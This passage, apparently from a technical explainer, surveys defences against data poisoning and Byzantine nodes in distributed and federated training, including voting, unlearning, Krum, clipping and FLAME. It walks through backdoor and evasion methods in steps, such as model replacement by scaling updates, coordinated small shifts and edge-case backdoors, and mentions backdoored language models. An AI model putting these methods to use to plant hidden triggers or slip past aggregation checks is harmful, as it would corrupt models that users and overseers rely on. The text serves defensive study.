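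Voting works much better when a language model has to pick from a list. In another test, 500 copies of a model, each fine-tuned on 100 examples, chose which of 150 software tools to call. For a typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to force a different valid call. Accuracy rose from 40 per cent without fine-tuning to 67 per cent, but a certified choice can still be wrong. On a single GPU, each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all 500 models at once would restore the speed but would need 500 times the hardware.

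The extra computation needed to run all the models is harder to avoid than extra computation in training. Each example goes to only one model, so total training work need not grow, and each model can be smaller because it has less data to learn from. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 narrow networks on 1.28 million images in a total of 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But the 16 networks took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, while the wide network took 15 seconds.

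The certificates for language models also cover only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted would be present in every voter. To rule that out, a developer would have to pretrain the voters separately. The 13-billion-weight model in the 250-document study trained on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 50 voters would leave 5.2 billion each, enough for about 260 million weights at the same ratio. Such a model would be less than half the size of the smallest one in the study, and 50 of them voting could not replace the original.

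In practice, voting may protect against attacks better than the theory guarantees. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data, far more than their certificates cover, to make models bring up a chosen subject such as Tesla. In the most vulnerable case, the attack worked 49 per cent of the time on a single model and 6 per cent on a vote of 20 models. This is encouraging, although the attack was not designed to beat a vote.

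### Removing a bad contributor

Keeping models apart is also useful after an attack, because it limits what has to be retrained. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed this in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) under the name SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. As in Deep Partition Aggregation, each model trains on its own shard, and the system combines only the models' answers. The trainer also divides each shard into slices and saves the weights before adding each new slice. To remove an example in slice 7 of shard 12, the trainer goes back to the weights that model 12 had before slice 7, deletes the example and resumes training from there, leaving the other models unchanged.

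SISA was designed to remove the data of people who withdraw it, but it works equally well for poison if someone has found the poison and knows which shard it went to. It has the same accuracy problem as voting. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA works well on simple tasks, but harder ones require a model already trained on other data. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that SISA also loses its advantage when the deletions fall in many shards. If a contributor's 200 examples are scattered at random over 50 shards, removing them means retraining about 49 of the 50 models. Putting all of a contributor's data in one shard avoids this and also limits a dishonest contributor to one vote.

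Any such removal requires a reliable record of what went into training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note about models with secret loyalties, proposes that AI companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, so that an insider cannot add unrecorded examples. Voting needs the same protection, because an insider with access to every shard can poison as many as necessary to change the result.

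FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, makes removal easier still by giving each contributor a detachable part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a public model of 7 billion weights. Each data owner copies some of its blocks and trains the copies, which together form an expert, on private data, while the rest of the public model stays frozen. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that describes which inputs the expert should handle. The organiser then joins the experts into one model, where a router uses these descriptions to send each token to a few suitable experts. The owners do not have to pool their data or train at the same time.

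The organiser can remove a contributor by deleting the expert and its description, without retraining. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. The full model, with eight experts including the public one, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

But FlexOlmo adds up the outputs of the chosen experts instead of taking a vote, so a single malicious expert can affect any token that the router sends to it. The expert's owner also supplies the description that the router uses to match tokens to it, and could presumably write one that matches more tokens than it should. Deleting the expert ends the attack, but the attack may go unnoticed. Deleting every private expert would still leave any poison in the public model.

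### Why averaging has no such guarantee

Federated averaging also begins with separate data, but it merges the results into one set of weights, which a single dishonest node can move any distance, as in the hospital example. When models vote instead, a corrupted model can only cast one wrong vote, however extreme its weights are. With averaging, every node also starts the next round from the merged weights, so after one round the attacker has affected every model.

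Developers accept this because a merged model learns from everyone's data and takes no more compute to run than a single node's model. However, the nodes' models have to be merged often. When Shi and colleagues trained models separately on mathematics, code and educational text and averaged the weights only at the end, the result scored 39.6 on a set of 24 tasks, barely above the public model's 36.9, while FlexOlmo scored 47.8. Frequent merging gives a dishonest node many chances to interfere, and the usual defence is to replace the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates.

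## Combining updates so that a dishonest minority cannot steer the model

Suppose five nodes each propose a change to the same weight. Four honest nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1, and one Byzantine node sends −100. The average of all five is −19.19, but the median (the middle value when sorted) is 1.0, close to the honest nodes' average of about 1.01.

A Byzantine node that can guess what the others will send can even choose the result. To make the average exactly 7, it sends 30.95. Giving the nodes different fixed weights does not help, because the attacker can scale its value to match. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule that adds up updates in fixed proportions can tolerate even one Byzantine node. A safer rule has to take into account how each update compares with the others.

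### Four ways to find the middle

An update to a whole model has one number for each weight, so it is a point in a space with millions or billions of dimensions. There are several ways to define the middle of a group of such points.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median for each weight separately. The trimmed mean also handles each weight separately, but discards the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of Byzantine nodes it should withstand. With f = 1, the trimmed mean of the five values above is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.05) ÷ 3, or about 0.98.

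The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The average minimises the total squared distance, so a distant update pulls on it much harder than a near one. Every update pulls equally hard on the geometric median, whatever its distance. For a single weight, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median, but for several weights it can be quite different from the coordinate-wise median. If three nodes send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

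Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian ruler who attacked the Byzantine Empire, picks one node's entire update and ignores the rest. The obvious way to do this would be to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding nodes can defeat that. If a sixth node joins the five above and sends −19.19, its value is exactly the average of all six, so it has the smallest total and wins. The node that sent −100 has moved the centre, and its partner is waiting there. Krum prevents this by counting only near neighbours:

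1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the n − f − 2 smallest of these distances, where n is the number of nodes. The total is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score.

In symbols, with Vᵢ for the update from node i,

score(i) = sum of ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ

With five nodes and f = 1, each update's score depends on its two nearest neighbours. The value 1.05 scores 0.005, the other honest values score between 0.0125 and 0.0325, and −100 scores more than 20,000. The server uses 1.05 because it has the lowest score.

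Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of nodes and f is the maximum number that are Byzantine. At most f of an update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours can be Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest, and this number must be at least one. Withstanding one Byzantine node therefore takes at least five nodes, and withstanding two takes seven. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) needs only an honest majority.

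The proof also requires the true gradient to be large compared with the noise in each node's estimate of it. Under Blanchard and colleagues' formula, the gradient must be about 23 times as long as the typical error when 12 of 51 nodes are Byzantine. Larger batches reduce the error, but only in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a good model, so the guarantee can lapse late in a run even if the number of Byzantine nodes stays the same.

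Krum also requires a lot of computation when there are many nodes. It compares every pair of complete updates, which means 4,950 comparisons for 100 nodes and about 50 million for 10,000. Krum wastes most of the honest nodes' work, too. MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates, usually does better in practice, but it had no proof of robustness until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) supplied one. The paper's bounds for MultiKrum are never worse than those for Krum, and are better in realistic conditions.

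In their basic forms, all these rules give every node equal weight, however many examples it has, so a node gains nothing by exaggerating its number of records. In the earlier hospital example, the median of 2.60, 2.20 and 1.90 is 2.20 however many records the smallest hospital claims, and it stays at 2.20 if that hospital sends 12.00. But the honest average was 2.06, so the median also reduces the influence of the hospital with the most patients. Equal weighting also gives more influence to an attacker who can pose as many nodes.

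### How far a rule can stray

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a single yardstick for all such rules. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and whichever n − f of them are honest,

(distance from the rule's result to the honest average)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest updates)

The variance is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their average. A small κ means that attackers can distort the result by little more than the ordinary disagreement among honest nodes. The plain average has no finite κ if even one node is Byzantine.

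No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose, for example, that four of five nodes send 0, the fifth sends 1, and one of the five is Byzantine. If the fifth node is Byzantine, the honest nodes have zero variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. If the fifth node is honest and one of the zeros is false, the honest average is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so returning 0 gives a squared error of 0.0625, a third of the variance. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it must return 0 in both, and κ must be at least 1/3, which is f/(n − 2f) for n = 5 and f = 1.

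| Byzantine nodes out of 100 | Smallest possible κ | Possible error, as a multiple of the honest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 49 | 24.5 | 4.9 |

The error stays finite with any minority of Byzantine nodes, but with 49 out of 100 it could be large enough to make the rule's answer useless.

The trimmed mean comes within a constant factor of this bound as long as the Byzantine share stays clearly below a half. Krum and the two medians do not, because their κ stays at around a constant even when only one node in a thousand is Byzantine. In Krum's case, this is because it returns a single node's update, with all of that node's noise.

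### Small lies that add up

The early defences assumed that an attacker would send something extreme. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small false updates can do serious harm if the dishonest nodes coordinate them. Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 nodes:

1. The attacker's nodes first train honestly. From their results, the attacker estimates the average update for each weight and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the nodes spread around the average.
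2. A majority is 26 nodes, so the attacker needs two honest nodes on its side.
3. If the honest updates follow a bell curve, about two in 50 will lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average by chance.
4. All 24 dishonest nodes send the average plus 1.75 standard deviations. With the two honest nodes above them, they outnumber the rest, and the median lands on the false value.

The attacker doesn't need to see anyone else's data. The same false updates also get past Krum. In a model with a million weights, every honest update is far from the average on some weights, while the false one is slightly off on all of them, so its total distance can be just as small. Identical false updates are also at zero distance from each other, which improves their scores.

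Baruch and colleagues trained a small network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a fifth of the nodes dishonest, each shifting its values by one standard deviation. Without an attack, the network reached 59.6 per cent accuracy. Under attack, it lost 66 per cent of that accuracy with Krum and 45 per cent with a trimmed mean. It lost 52 per cent with Bulyan, which runs Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates and then takes a trimmed mean of them. With Krum, the network lost a third of its accuracy even when 5 per cent of the nodes were dishonest.

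Plain averaging did best, losing 28 per cent, because it diluted the false updates with all the honest ones. This shows that a robust rule can make a subtle attack more damaging. Averaging is still unsafe, though, because the attacker can have one node send an enormous update in case the server uses averaging. An attacker can also use the same hidden range to plant a backdoor.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that the problem extends beyond the rules Baruch and colleagues tested. For any rule that uses only the current round's updates, there are simple training problems where an attacker can keep the model away from the best weights forever. The remaining error grows with the share of Byzantine nodes and with the noise in the gradients. In any one round, the false shift looks like ordinary noise, but it adds up because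 the attacker pushes the same way every round, while noise varies in direction and mostly cancels out.

Their remedy uses this difference. Each node sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

new momentum = (1 − β) × latest gradient + β × previous momentum

If the noise is independent from round to round, its standard deviation falls to about 23 per cent of the original when β is 0.9, and to about 7 per cent when β is 0.99. A constant shift does not shrink, so with β at 0.9, a false value one standard deviation from the average, which was easy to hide before, is now more than four standard deviations out. The attacker can make the shift smaller, but then it does less than a quarter of the harm.

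The server combines the momentums by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result, limits how far each node can pull away from it, and averages:

new result = old result + average of (update − old result), with each difference shortened to a length of at most τ

Suppose the old result for one weight is 1.0, τ is 0.2, and the nodes send the five values from the start of this section. The honest differences are −0.1, 0, 0.05 and 0.1, and the server shortens the false difference of −101 to −0.2. The average is −0.03, so the new result is 0.97. Clipping keeps unusual updates but reduces their influence, whereas Krum and the trimmed mean discard them. Clipping also needs only one pass over the updates and doesn't compare them in pairs.

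In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes, clipping with momentum was very close in accuracy to a run without attackers, even against the attack of Baruch and colleagues. The proof for clipping covers at most 10 per cent Byzantine nodes, and its constants are so large that it is little help in predicting the error in practice. It also assumes that the same nodes stay Byzantine throughout. If a different group could turn dishonest in every round, the same impossibility result would apply to all methods, including those with memory. The defence therefore seems better suited to a few hospitals that take part in every round than to phones, which mostly have no history to average.

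Momentum is also less reliable when nodes hold different data. Allouah and colleagues used it, with β at 0.9, to train a network on handwritten digits split very unevenly among 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine. Without attackers, the network reached 98 per cent accuracy. Under a tuned version of the attack by Baruch and colleagues, it reached 92 per cent with the geometric median, 76 with the trimmed mean, 69 with the coordinate-wise median and 10 with Krum, no better than guessing.

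Clipping uses the previous result as its reference point, which every node can work out from the weights that the server sends. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) used this reference point to design false updates that include a push at right angles to it. These updates do not point against the direction of training, so they can avoid being clipped while still leading the model off course. The attack cut accuracy by up to 33 per cent, and also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. The paper also proposes an improved defence that needs about as much computation as clipping.

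### When honest nodes disagree

Most of these proofs assume that every node draws its examples from the same source, so honest updates differ only by chance. But data from hospitals, phones and companies differ in lasting ways. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi give a minimal example. If about half the nodes send +1 and the rest send −1, the true average is close to 0, but Krum and the medians return +1 or −1, whichever is slightly more common.

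The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on handwritten digits. In the first test, some digits were much rarer than others, different nodes held different digits, and all 20 nodes were honest. In the second, the digits were equally common but still unevenly spread among 25 nodes, and five dishonest nodes copied one honest node.

| Rule | All nodes honest | Five of 25 copy an honest node |
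|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

With no attacker, Krum and the medians learned the two or three most common digits and largely ignored the rest. The overall score understates this failure because the test images were as unbalanced as the training images. The copying attack succeeds by making one node's data look more typical than they are. It is very hard to stop because every false update is a copy of one that an honest node sent.

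Bucketing, proposed by Karimireddy and colleagues, can avoid some of this damage. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. These averages resemble each other more than single updates do, but one Byzantine node corrupts its whole group's average. With groups of two, two Byzantine nodes among 20 can corrupt two of the ten averages, doubling the bad share from 10 to 20 per cent.

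Allouah and colleagues replaced the random groups with nearest neighbour mixing. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting itself. If the original rule has robustness coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1), which is small when few nodes are Byzantine. The next table shows each rule's worst accuracy across five attacks in the same 17-node test.

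| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing is clearly better, but the best result is still 19 points below the 98 per cent that the network reached without attackers. Some loss is unavoidable. If G² is the largest possible variance among the honest nodes' gradients, no method can guarantee to bring the squared length of the overall honest gradient below a floor of the order of

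(f/n) × G²

This length would be zero at a perfect solution. Only fewer Byzantine nodes or more similar data can lower the floor, however long training runs. Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing reaches the floor, up to a constant factor, for any Byzantine share below half.

That result assumes a fixed limit on how much honest gradients can differ. If the differences can grow with the gradients, the tolerable share of Byzantine nodes also falls. Suppose one weight matters only for a rare disease. Three of five hospitals have no patients with the disease, so they send a gradient of 0 whatever the weight is. The fourth has real records that pull the weight towards 10, and the fifth has invented records that pull it towards −10. No formula can identify the dishonest hospital, even though it is only one of five.

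More generally, if the honest gradients can typically differ from their average by B times the length of that average, no rule can withstand a Byzantine share of

1 ÷ (2 + B²)

When all the nodes have the same data, B is 0 and the limit is a half. In the hospital example, B² is 3, so the limit is one in five. If 98 other hospitals had no relevant patients, the limit would be one in a hundred. There must therefore be an honest majority among the nodes that have relevant data, not just among all the nodes.

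The harm from robust rules falls mostly on people with unusual data. Suppose that 15 of 100 phone users speak a dialect, and that their phones send +1 for a weight that helps with it while the other phones send 0. The plain average is 0.15, so the model slowly learns the dialect. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that guards against 20 Byzantine nodes, because it discards the 20 highest values, including all 15 from the dialect speakers. This happens in every round, and stronger protection makes it worse. A model could score well overall and still work badly for these users, so an operator who adopts a robust rule should also test the model separately on small groups.

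### Comparing updates with trusted data

A server with some clean data of its own can judge updates without relying on the majority. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small trusted dataset in every round to produce a reference update. It scores each node's update by the cosine of the angle between that update and the reference, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. Negative scores count as 0. The server then scales all the updates to the length of the reference and averages them in proportion to their scores. If three nodes score 0.8, 0.6 and −0.9, their updates get weights of 57, 43 and 0 per cent.

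The scaling removes any advantage from sending a huge update, so a dishonest node can influence the result only through the direction of its update. In principle the method could work even if most nodes were dishonest. Özfatura and colleagues object that many federated systems exist because the server may not hold such data. They also point out that FLTrust does not use momentum, which suggests it could miss small shifts repeated over many rounds.

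Balance, a related defence, accepts an update only if it is close enough to a reference (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*). The permitted distance is a multiple of the reference's length, and the multiple shrinks as training goes on. The server then takes a plain average of the accepted updates.

Both methods depend heavily on what the reference data contain. If the trusted examples include no dialect speech, an honest update based only on dialect speech may be at right angles to the reference and score 0, just like a useless one. Someone who tampers with the reference data could make the server reject honest nodes and accept dishonest ones. The trusted dataset therefore becomes a new single point of failure, and its owner gains some power over what the model can learn.

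### Rules for networks without a server

In peer-to-peer training, each node has to apply a robust rule to the updates its neighbours send. Unlike a server, it can use its own update as a trusted reference point. Otherwise it is in a worse position, because it receives only a few updates and a Byzantine node can send different values to different neighbours.

A small minority of the whole network can also be a majority in one neighbourhood. Suppose 100 nodes form a ring and each exchanges updates only with its two neighbours. Two Byzantine nodes on opposite sides of the ring can split the honest nodes into two groups that exchange updates only through them, and could then lead the groups to different models. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a clipping method for such networks tolerates a share of Byzantine nodes that depends on how well connected the network is. More connections raise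 this limit but require sending more data.

Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, avoid the problem of neighbourhoods by having all the nodes compute one median together. They arrange the nodes into a tree of small, randomly chosen committees and find the median for each weight by repeated halving:

1. The search starts from a range that must contain the median, for example −1 to 1.
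2. Every node answers yes or no to whether its own value is at or below the midpoint.
3. The committees add up the answers under cryptographic protection, so that nobody sees an individual one, and add a little random noise to the total.
4. If more than half the answers are yes, the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the upper half.

Eleven rounds narrow a range of 2 to less than 0.001. A Byzantine node can give at most one wrong answer in each round. It cannot send a value such as −100, and the committees count an invalid answer as a no.

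GISKARD tolerates fewer than a quarter of the nodes being Byzantine, while a median on an honest server tolerates just under half. The lower limit comes from the cryptography and the need for every committee to have enough honest members, not from the median itself. Touat and colleagues also assume that messages arrive within a known time and that the attacker chooses which nodes to corrupt before the protocol starts. Volunteers' machines on home connections may well break the first assumption, and an attacker who can bribe or hack committee members during a run would break the second.

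### What recent evaluations support

Nearly all the accuracy figures above date from 2019 to 2023 and are best read as history. They show how particular attacks defeat particular rules, but the models were tiny. Baruch and colleagues used networks with about 80,000 and 1 million weights, and the *Agora* model has more than 8,000 times as many weights as the larger of these.

More recent work has not found a single best rule. In 2024, Yue and colleagues tested rules without giving the server the type of attack or the number of attackers. Several groups could attack at once with different methods, and some could send decoys to divert the server's defences from the others. None of the leading rules worked in every case. Yue and colleagues got better results by having the server choose among several rules during training, but they also designed a new attack that did 5 to 15 per cent more damage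 than earlier ones.

One counterargument is that researchers may have exaggerated the danger, because many of the strongest attacks assume that the attacker knows every honest node's update, which is rarely realistic. This is a fair objection to some of the worst results, but it applies less to the attack of Baruch and colleagues, which needs only the attacker's own nodes, provided that those nodes hold data similar to the honest nodes' data.

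MultiKrum now has a proof as well as a good record in practice. In Touat and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, their approximate median produced models about as good as those from established robust rules. They tested the protocol with up to a million participants, but these tests don't show how well it works for very large models. Differences between nodes' data remain a central weakness, according to the 2025 survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, a 2026 survey, says that defences against a dishonest server are still inadequate. For example, a server can claim to use the trimmed mean but apply a different rule if the nodes can't check.

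None of these results shows how the rules perform on language models with billions of weights. Models split by layers are also harder to protect, because a rule can only compare updates to the same weights. If 48 nodes held a model in 16 stages, each stage would have three nodes. Krum's guarantee would not apply, because it requires at least five nodes per stage to withstand one Byzantine node. The median could withstand one Byzantine node in each stage, but two in the same stage would control that stage's weights, even though they make up only 4 per cent of the network.

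## Backdoors planted through poisoned updates

An attacker who ruins a model's overall performance will probably be noticed, because the server can test the model on ordinary data. But a backdoor barely changes accuracy on that data. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to label green cars as birds. The CIFAR-10 photographs include only about 30 green cars, so mislabelling all of them would lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A tester would see nothing unusual without checking green cars specifically.

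The example comes from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) by Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, who also trained a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Ordinary users can trigger either backdoor without knowing, because neither requires anyone to tamper with the input.

Federated learning can make this kind of attack easier. Someone who slips poisoned documents into a company's training set, as in the 250-document study, can't control how the company trains on them. A federated node runs the training itself, so a dishonest one can choose its own learning rate, train for longer and edit the weights before sending them. Nobody else can see its data or check the labels. The server also has to accept unusual updates, because honest nodes hold such different data. If it uses secure aggregation, cryptography that reveals only the sum of the updates, it can't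 inspect individual updates at all.

### Replacing the model in one round

If a dishonest node simply trains on mislabelled examples and sends the result, averaging with the honest updates cancels most of the effect. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a single update of this kind failed to plant a backdoor. They got round the problem by enlarging the update, a method they call model replacement:

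1. The attacker's node receives the current weights like every other node.
2. It trains on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples until its model handles both.
3. It multiplies the difference between its model and the current one by a factor s, which cancels the shrinking effect of the average.
4. The server averages the updates. The honest ones largely cancel each other out, and the result is close to the attacker's model.

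In symbols, the node sends

submitted weights = current weights + s × (backdoored weights − current weights)

For a plain average of 100 nodes with equal amounts of data, s is 100. Suppose one weight is 2.00 in the shared model and 2.03 in the backdoored model. If the attacker sends 2.03 and the other 99 nodes average 2.00, the new weight is 2.0003. If the attacker instead sends 2.00 + 100 × 0.03 = 5.00, the new weight is (99 × 2.00 + 5.00) ÷ 100 = 2.03. The same happens to every other weight, so the attacker's model replaces the shared one.

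Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 100 nodes and a word predictor with about 80,000, each representing one Reddit user. One update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 per cent without affecting ordinary accuracy. A single update could also plant ten backdoors, each at least 90 per cent successful. In longer attacks on the image classifier, an attacker who controlled 1 per cent of the nodes did as well as one who controlled 20 per cent but only poisoned their data.

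The method requires honest updates to cancel out, which happens only when the model is nearly finished, and the attacker needs a fair idea of how the server will scale the updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the method less realistic in real deployments for reasons like these. However, the attacker doesn't need the exact scaling factor, since a smaller one can still plant a working backdoor.

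### Limiting the size of each update

The value 5.00 in the example is suspicious because it is so far from 2.00. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, proposed a simple reply called norm clipping. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes to all the weights. The server sets a maximum length M and shortens anything longer:

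clipped update = update ÷ max(1, length ÷ M)

If the limit M is 3, the method scales an update of length 12 down to length 3 and leaves an update of length 2 unchanged. It measures each update's length from the current model, unlike centred clipping.

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round used 30 nodes, one of them dishonest, and the backdoor made the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90 per cent of the honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting the length to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, because one attacker among 30 could move the average by no more than 0.1 per round. A limit of 5 was too loose. The attack also became much weaker when fewer than 1 per cent of all nodes were dishonest.

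Clipping therefore depends on attackers being few and honest updates being short enough to permit a tight limit. It also restricts only what a node can do in one round. Suppose the server in the 100-node example lets each node change the weight by at most 0.30. The attacker can no longer send 5.00, but can send 0.30 in each of ten rounds. Each change moves the average by 0.003, so the weight still reaches 2.03 unless the honest nodes push it back. Attackers can also split a trigger among several nodes.

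Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, turned this idea into a working attack. The dishonest node trains the backdoor into its copy of the model, and whenever its weights move too far from the shared model, it pulls them back to the permitted distance. The backdoor got past norm clipping, Krum, MultiKrum and the geometric median with the attacker taking part in one round out of ten. Krum even helped the attacker, because when it selects a backdoored update, that update isn't averaged with honest ones.

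### Backdoors on rare inputs

Honest nodes that have correctly labelled green cars will gradually undo a backdoor on green cars. An attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that honest nodes hardly ever have. Wang and colleagues call these edge-case backdoors. They define an edge-case set as one in which every input has a probability of at most p, where p is small but not zero. Their examples include:

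- photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled as trucks;
- 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled as 1s;
- favourable tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative.

The attacks worked when 0.5 to 1 per cent of the nodes were dishonest. To get past clipping and the geometric median, the attacker only had to train normally on a poisoned dataset, without manipulating the update. Krum and MultiKrum stopped this simpler attack on the image classifier. The backdoors weakened when honest nodes also held the rare images with correct labels, but were still fairly strong when honest nodes held half of them.

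Krum succeeded against the simpler attack, but it excluded the nodes that could have corrected the backdoor along with the one that planted it. When ten honest nodes had correctly labelled Southwest planes, Krum never selected any of their updates. The dialect speakers in the earlier example lose their influence in the same way.

Searching the finished model for a backdoor is also difficult. Wang and colleagues proved that checking whether a network agrees with a trusted reference on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. They also built networks in which the backdoor covers such a tiny share of possible inputs that a gradient-based search would almost certainly miss it. These are worst-case results, and a tester who can guess the trigger may find a particular backdoor easily.

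### How long a backdoor lasts

When the attacker stops taking part, honest training starts to overwrite the backdoor, at a speed that depends largely on when the attacker planted it. In a run of 10,000 rounds, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the word predictor soon disappeared if they dated from the very early rounds, when honest nodes were still making large changes in the same direction. Backdoors planted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time.

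Rare triggers also last longer. A backdoor on cars in front of a striped wall outlasted the one on green cars, probably because the honest nodes' photographs more closely resembled the green cars. In text, backdoors with common trigger phrases faded sooner, but even a fairly weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. At the pace of the Japanese Gboard run described earlier, 20 rounds would take about six hours.

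Backdoors last especially long in word predictors because of how these models store vocabulary. Each word has its own list of numbers, called an embedding, and embeddings made up 94 per cent of the weights in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model. A node changes only the embeddings of words in its own data, so few honest nodes change the embeddings of words in a rare phrase. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes backdoors deliberately tied to rare words. With clipping, these backdoors developed more slowly during training but ended up almost as strong as without it.

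A backdoor can also return after seeming to disappear. In the image tests, its success rate fell just after the attack and then rose again over later rounds. If the server's operator checked for a known trigger only once, at the low point, they could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

### Adding noise

The server can also add a small random number to each weight after averaging. This is meant to weaken the backdoor but preserve ordinary skills, which many nodes keep reinforcing. The technique comes from differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one participant's data can affect a result. It is called "weak differential privacy" because defenders usually add much less noise than real privacy requires.

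In Sun and colleagues' digit test, adding noise largely stopped the attack at the clipping limit of 5, which had been too loose on its own, and ordinary accuracy fell little. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the benefit varied by task. On CIFAR-10, clipping cut the backdoor's success from 90 to 26 per cent, and a tighter limit with noise cut it to 16 per cent, with hardly any effect on ordinary accuracy. On Reddit text, three backdoors still worked 60 to 70 per cent of the time with clipping, and two of them still worked about 55 per cent of the time when noise was added.

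Stronger noise stops more attacks but damages the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping and noise together on the word predictor, with 1,000 nodes per round. When 50 of the nodes were dishonest, some backdoors still worked, and the settings that blocked them also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* reports that a backdoor triggered by rare words still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, even with noise strong enough to harm the main task.

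Adding noise also reduces accuracy unevenly. When Wang and colleagues added enough to stop the Southwest backdoor, accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on the test images as a whole.

### Filtering, clipping and noise together

FLAME, by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, tries to get by with less noise by removing the most harmful updates first. In each round, the server does the following:

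1. It measures the angle between every pair of submitted models and looks for a cluster that contains more than half of them.
2. It discards every model outside that cluster.
3. It measures how far each submitted model, including the discarded ones, has moved from the current model. The median distance becomes the clipping limit.
4. It shortens any remaining update that exceeds the limit and takes a plain average.
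5. It adds noise in proportion to the limit.

Angles are useful because enlarging an update doesn't change its direction. Suppose five updates have lengths 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 40. The limit is the median length, 1.5, so if the longest update passes the filter, the server shortens it to 1.5. As long as most nodes are honest, an attacker cannot raise the limit above the length of the longest honest update. Honest updates get shorter late in training, so the limit falls, and the noise falls with it.

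Earlier filters often sorted updates into two groups and discarded the smaller, which wasted honest updates when nobody was attacking. An attacker could also send decoys that formed one group by themselves, leaving the backdoored updates grouped with the honest ones. FLAME avoids both problems by allowing only one group and treating every update outside it as an outlier.

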